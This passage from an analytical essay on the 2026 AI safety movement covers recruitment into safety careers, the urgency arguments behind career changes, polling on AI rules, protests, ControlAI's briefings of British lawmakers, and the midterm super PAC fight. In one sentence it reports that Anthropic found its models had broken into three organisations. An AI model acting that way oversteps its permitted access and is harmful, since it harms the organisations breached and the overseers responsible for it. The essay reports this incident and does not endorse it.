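Critics of recruitment point out that many people who come to AI safety end up working for the companies that cause the concern. Only one respondent (1.4%) to the 2024 MATS survey reported working on AI capabilities, but alumni who had gone to build more powerful systems had less reason to answer, and respondents chose their own label. Safety and capabilities work also overlap, as Kidd discussed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* in January 2026. For example, a technique that makes a model follow its instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. The 23 interviews describe safety staff at AI companies who have to reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at tasks such as coding.

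In 2024 Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, called on 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board. Conor Barnes, who runs the board, replied that it listed only OpenAI roles related to safety and security, and that people in those roles could do a lot of good. Defenders of such jobs also argue that employees can change a company from inside. Rodriguez cites Claire Zabel of Coefficient Giving, who thinks that how employees use their voice might matter more than anything else they do at a company. Hubinger's public support for Coxon is an example of an employee speaking out.

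Supporters and critics of recruitment both tend to forget, when it doesn't suit them, that someone else would usually have filled the job. A company that loses one good engineer will usually hire another, so a single recruit does little to speed up AI or, in a routine safety job, to make it safer. A recruit is useful when they do something the next candidate wouldn't have done, such as refusing to sign off a test or starting a new line of research. Programmes could learn more about this by recording what their alumni work on five years later, instead of asking whether they are "in the field".

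### Urgency and career decisions

Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* reports that Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI, published a post called "Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything" shortly after Coxon's resignation. Rodriguez asked her listeners to make a plan that week and to apply for several jobs before Christmas, based on a calculation by Zabel. If people have only a year left to influence AI, and a career change takes three months, they have nine useful months, and waiting one month wastes 11% of that time.

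The calculation is right for someone who is sure that only a year remains. With ten years left, the same month would be less than 1% of the remaining time, and spending it on finding a job that fits would probably be worthwhile. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sees a real chance of superintelligence in 2027, but worries that some people are treating it as the expected outcome. He thinks a plan is bad if it assumes more time than that or if it fails when superintelligence takes longer to arrive.

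At a picnic in San Francisco that autumn, Marketplace met several people who were changing their lives. Matthew Khoriaty had turned down a nearly $200,000 job at Amazon for an AI safety fellowship that paid a third as much. Skye Gunasekaran was questioning her plans for a PhD. Elliot Callender, who organises protests, said he now crosses the road in front of moving cars, because saving ten seconds is worth a one-in-100-million chance of being hit. If he is right about the odds, the trade makes sense for anyone with less than about 32 years to live. But drivers kill roughly 7,000 American pedestrians a year, so even if every American crossed five roads a day, an ordinary crossing would be riskier than he assumes.

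Khoriaty's decision looks sensible by Mowshowitz's standard, since a software engineer can go back to industry after a fellowship. Abandoning a degree or spending one's savings is harder to reverse. Rodriguez acknowledges that some of the lowest points of her twenties came while she was applying for jobs in effective altruism, and that many people drop out once they see how much work the change takes. She also discloses that Coefficient Giving funds both 80,000 Hours and some of the groups she recommends. But she asks people to try even if they may fail, and demoralisation was one of the two main harms that 80,000 Hours' own users reported. The best advice in her appeal comes from Calum Best, who moved from global health to AI safety after two years of hesitation. He suggests starting with one application, one conversation or one evening of reading, which risks little whether the crisis comes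 in one year or in twenty.

### Applications after September 2026

Nobody seems to have published figures showing whether the attention of autumn 2026 brought in more applicants. Application deadlines would have hidden much of any effect anyway. MATS closed applications for its winter programme on 6 September, a few days before Coxon announced his resignation. Larkin (2026) noted in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* that many other programmes had closed their winter rounds by October.

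BlueDot would be a better source of evidence, because it launched monthly courses in 2025 and could compare applications in August with those in October. The comparison would have to allow for existing growth, since applications for career advice from 80,000 Hours rose by 19% between 2023 and 2024 without any comparable event. BlueDot could also check how many of the autumn's applicants finished the course. A person who applies the day after watching a frightening interview may be less committed than one who has been reading about AI for a year. Employers already have more beginners than they can train, so only the second kind of applicant would help them much.

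## From public concern to political action

Most people who worry about AI can't take a job in AI safety, but they can act as citizens. 80,000 Hours thinks that together they could have more effect than the AI companies. It argues that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already want companies to develop AI more carefully, but that the issue isn't yet very important to them. Politicians fear public opinion, especially being blamed for a disaster after ignoring a warning. By this argument, if AI risk became one of voters' top two or three concerns and governments knew it, even a treaty with China would be much easier to reach.

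### What the majority agrees with

How many people support a policy depends heavily on the alternatives a pollster offers them. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,007 likely US voters in June 2026. Many of its questions required a choice between two policies, and the same ban sometimes appeared with a different alternative in another question.

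| Proposed ban | Alternative | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI more powerful than today's | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| AI more powerful than today's | Mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| A local data centre | A data centre with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| A local data centre | A data centre with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

An advocate and an opponent could truthfully report very different shares of voters who preferred a ban on more powerful AI, 63% and 21% respectively. The AI Policy Institute concludes that voters were more opposed to leaving the industry ungoverned than they were in favor of a prohibition. That interpretation fits both figures.

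In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they show they can control it. Only 21% chose a similar policy, a ban lasting until research proved more powerful systems safe. The 82% were responding to a single statement, with no alternative policies to choose from, and people tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable.

Across eight questions about federal oversight, support ranged from 59% to 78%, a spread that reflects differences in the proposals as well as the wording. The highest figure was for standards explicitly meant to prevent bioweapons and loss of control, and mentioning those dangers probably raised support. Even the least popular proposal, national-security testing, had more than twice as many supporters as opponents, and on most questions the parties were within a few points of each other. Majority support for some kind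 of compulsory rules looks solid. Support for a halt looks weaker. In Politico's September poll, as reported by Common Dreams, 48% favoured pausing the development of more advanced models and 31% favoured continuing.

### Why a majority can lose

Suppose a legislator represents 100,000 voters. Of these, 70,000 support rules on AI, but only 2% of the supporters, or 1,400 people, would change their vote over it. Another 20,000 oppose the rules, and 10% of them, or 2,000 people, would change their vote. Supporting the rules would therefore lose the legislator a net 600 votes. If the share of supporters who would change their vote doubled to 4%, supporting the rules would gain a net 800 votes, even if nobody changed their mind about AI.

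In April 2013 a proposal to extend background checks on American gun buyers won 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed, although polls showed that about nine in ten Americans supported such checks. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips (2012) compared 39 state policies with public opinion in each state and found that policy matched the majority's view only about half the time, though more often on issues that received more attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper studied rules on company takeovers and argued that organised business usually gets its way when voters aren't paying attention. His findings suggest that AI safety advocates would not do better out of the public eye, because AI companies have far more lobbyists.

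Politicians also need to know what voters think. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson (2011) polled people in New Mexico about a spending plan and sent a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those who received the results were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. Advocates could try the same with polls about AI, which would be much cheaper than a campaign to change public opinion.

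### What people have done

People often tell pollsters that they would sign, write or march. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran (2006) combined the results of 47 experiments, many of them about health, that had changed people's intentions. On average, intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36.

There are fewer records of people taking political action on AI than of their opinions about it, and most of the recorded actions take little effort. The campaign group ControlAI has a mailing list of more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in the UK, and offers them a tool for emailing politicians. The UK subscribers have sent over 10,000 emails, which led an estimated five to ten parliamentarians to sign ControlAI's statement on AI risk, or roughly one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails.

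Contact seems to work better when it is more personal. 80,000 Hours cites surveys in which over 90% of US congressional staff said that a visit or personalised email from a constituent would help sway an undecided member. Staff have a reason to tell voters that their letters matter, but an experiment also found an effect. Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole (2015) had constituents phone a random selection of Michigan legislators about an anti-bullying bill. The calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. No industry spends millions to defeat anti-bullying bills, so the effect on an AI bill might be smaller.

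Far more people have voted against data centres. In November 2026, voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures that limited their construction, including an outright ban in Ohio, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). In a survey of 1,000 adults that August, 65% opposed data centres in their own community. Asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills, while 13% expressed broad distrust of AI and its industry. These votes show that people will act on AI when it affects their water supply or electricity bill, but they are weak evidence that people would act to prevent a catastrophe.

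Donations reveal even less about the public, since most of the money spent on AI in the midterms came from wealthy people in technology.

### A small protest in San Francisco

In March 2026, a protest called Stop the AI Race took place outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts the turnout at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly earnest white men. Yet by one measure in an NBC News poll, voters felt worse about AI than about ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency.

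Transformer blames the movement's insularity. AI safety advocates had spent years talking to researchers, executives and officials without building a public following. Their demands were also hedged, such as the demand that chief executives commit to a pause if everyone else does too. The article recommends a coalition with people who worry about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance, even if advocates lose some control of the message.

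PauseAI had tried this in London a month earlier. It organised its February march with Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns against AI's existing harms, and the two groups had equal numbers there, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. About 300 people marched, a record for a protest solely about the risks of AI but a tiny turnout for a city of nine million. A broader message alone doesn't seem to be enough to draw a large crowd.

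Normally, only a small share of the people concerned about an issue join a protest. Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema (1987) studied a Dutch community before a huge demonstration in The Hague against nuclear missiles. About 75% of the people they questioned sympathised with its aims, about 10% intended to go and 4% went. Churches, unions and political parties helped to mobilise people for that demonstration, while AI safety advocates have no comparable organisations to mobilise people. The San Francisco protest is therefore better evidence of weak organisation than of weak concern. It also took place before the Hugging Face break-in, so turnout might be higher now.

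Protest turnout can affect election results. Andreas Madestam and colleagues (2013) compared places where it rained on the day of the conservative Tea Party's 2009 tax protests with places where it stayed dry. The dry places had larger rallies, and Republicans won more votes there the following year.

A small group can instead get attention through disruption, as Stop AI has tried to do by blocking OpenAI's doors. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020) found in experiments that extreme tactics, such as blocking a road, reduced support for the movement that used them. Moderate groups may benefit, however. Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) had 2,772 people read about movements with a moderate and a radical faction, and support for the moderates rose when the other faction used radical tactics. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern when they surveyed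 about 1,400 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's M25 motorway. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of the more moderate Friends of the Earth. The survey had no control group because news of the disruption reached the whole country.

None of these studies concerned AI. The benefit to moderates depends on the public telling the factions apart, and Friends of the Earth was well known decades before Just Stop Oil existed. Many people who see Stop AI on the news will not know that PauseAI is a different organisation with different rules.

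### Briefing lawmakers one at a time

ControlAI began with legislators. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes more than 150 meetings with UK parliamentarians and their teams between September 2024 and February 2026. Of these, 140 were introductory briefings, and a parliamentarian attended all but 14. ControlAI asked each politician to support a statement on AI risk. The statement cites Nobel laureates, scientists and chief executives who have warned of extinction, describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI.

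The first staffers and members of parliament to see the statement predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed. This is evidence against the advice to keep the word out of meetings with officials. But the signatories only note that other people have warned of extinction, and they ask the government to keep a promise it had already made, so a politician could sign without expecting a catastrophe.

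lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, puts the total at 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, of whom 93 sat at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About 48.5% of politicians who hadn't supported the campaign before their meeting went on to sign. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of them signed because of the briefing. Politicians who agree to a meeting on superintelligence are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore the email, and some signed with no meeting at all. Events were also changing minds. García Martínez mentions sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI's progress as outside influences.

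The post by lgonza and a co-author compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it among the fastest. Both belong to a group that works with ControlAI, a conflict of interest they disclose. The ranking also depends on counting members of the House of Lords and the devolved legislatures. If we count only MPs, the post's own figures give a different order:

| Campaign | MPs | Months | MPs per month |
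|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 42 | 9.8 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 | 7.3 |
| ControlAI | about 46 | 16 | 2.9 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 | 66 | 2.9 |

Matching Zero Hour is still a respectable result for ControlAI, which had only about three people on this work, no contacts in Parliament and a subject that most politicians had never considered. The Big Ask counted MPs' signatures on a parliamentary motion. Signing one commits an MP to very little, but the campaign ended in the Climate Change Act.

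ControlAI could measure its effect by randomising the order of its invitations. It could draw up a list of 200 politicians, invite a random half now and the rest six months later, and compare how many in each half had spoken publicly about superintelligence before the second invitations went out. The comparison should include politicians who refuse a meeting, because leaving them out would bring back the selection problem.

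Legislators who sign a statement on AI risk may also decide not to pursue a law. Before ControlAI started, US Representative Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator in the world to have signed a statement on AI extinction risk, according to lgonza. Lieu had said he was "freaked out" by the most advanced AI systems and had called for regulation. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reports that a year later, while co-chairing the House's AI task force, he was unconvinced that Congress had to act. He didn't think fear alone was enough reason to legislate and wanted someone to identify the specific danger that a law would prevent. Industry lobbying had grown in the meantime.

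In Britain the signatures have led to some parliamentary activity. ControlAI takes credit for two debates in the House of Lords in its *2025 Impact report*. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a supporter, tabled an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. On 8 September he introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence (Mondaq, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026). Bills from individual MPs rarely become law. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back this one, but the government replied that it was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026).

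ControlAI's influence on this bill is unusually clear because the organisation wrote the text, and Sobel had proposed related powers months before that summer's incidents. But ControlAI has had little contact with the ministers who decide government policy. Over roughly the same period, official records list about one ministerial meeting about AI with ControlAI, compared with at least 530 with the industry and its allies.

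### What followed the warnings of 2026

In July, AI company employees published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Six weeks later, Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Altman endorsed the idea. The shared phrase suggests that the letter influenced how executives talked, but its effect on their actions is harder to see. Understanding AI reported that in September some company leaders said they were willing to slow down, especially if their rivals did the same. A promise on that condition doesn't commit any company to slow down first.

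Incidents explain some of the companies' actions better than warnings such as letters and resignations do. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, according to Mondaq, and Anthropic then discovered that its models had broken into three organisations.

Senator Bernie Sanders announced his bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, so the resignation can't have prompted it. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules, and companies that broke the law could be forcibly dissolved, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders's office said that recent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta made the bill necessary. Sanders also quoted the employees' July warning letter, as NDTV's *Bernie Sanders'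 New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026) reports. The letter gave him an argument, but he had called for a pause before and might well have proposed the bill without it. Coxon's resignation may have helped later, when the full bill came out on 23 September with endorsements from current employees of AI companies. Even so, the bill was unlikely to pass Congress, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

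ControlAI's founder, Miotti, claims a larger effect for Coxon, writing in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that Coxon's warning "caused lawmakers the world over to wake up". Many politicians did speak up that month, but some had started earlier. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* describes a letter in which Senator Josh Hawley asked OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack. Hawley was asking about an event, which Lieu had said was missing in 2024.

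On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Two weeks earlier he had dismissed calls for guardrails, so public pressure before an election may have changed his mind. But the companies had their own reasons to sign a voluntary agreement that nobody can enforce in court, including the hope of avoiding a law. Records of who proposed the accord, and when, would help show how much public pressure and the companies' interests each mattered.

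The British government changed its tone but did not adopt the ban. On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was at a "tipping point" and that Britain would make control of AI the main goal of its year leading the G20. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he cited the judgement of the government's AI Security Institute and disclosed an AI-assisted cyberattack on his welfare department. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office by May, before the summer's incidents, but Burnham had more recent and more official reasons for concern.

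### Money and votes in the midterms

Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on American elections, fought over AI regulation in 2026. Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen, wants light federal rules. Public First, whose donors include Amodei, wants stricter ones. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won, with two races still uncalled, while Public First spent over $63 million and 10 of its 17 candidates won.

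Those win rates, 85% and 59%, don't measure what the money achieved, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. An analysis published five days before the election, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The industry's candidates did badly in competitive races. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counts nine losses in the first twelve called, though its figures combine AI and cryptocurrency money. Leading the Future's allies lost their largest general-election bet, in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*; Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

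The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law, lost after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Public First had spent $15 million supporting him, though the race is often described as industry money defeating a reformer. Leading the Future may have lost more in the aftermath than it gained from the victory. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's employees protested and Brockman backed out of a planned $25 million donation. This is some of the best evidence from 2026 that employees can change an executive's decisions by speaking up.

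It is less clear whether AI as an issue helped the Democrats win Congress. Several successful candidates had campaigned against data centres, including Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa, the new governor of Texas. In the August survey described by Talking Points Memo, 48% of people who opposed data centres planned to vote for a Democrat for the House and 25% for a Republican. The link remained after the researchers allowed for party and ideology, but the survey measured only how people planned to vote, and the link could have other causes. Miller and colleagues also say that national conditions were strongly against the Republicans. A better test would compare Democrats who campaigned on AI with similar Democrats who didn't, to see which group improved more on the party's previous result in the same districts.

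The new Congress will include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety bills, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law. Public First helped elect both. A federal law will still need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature, or enough votes to override his veto, so its supporters need Republican support. Some Republicans seem open to persuasion. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, and he then endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.
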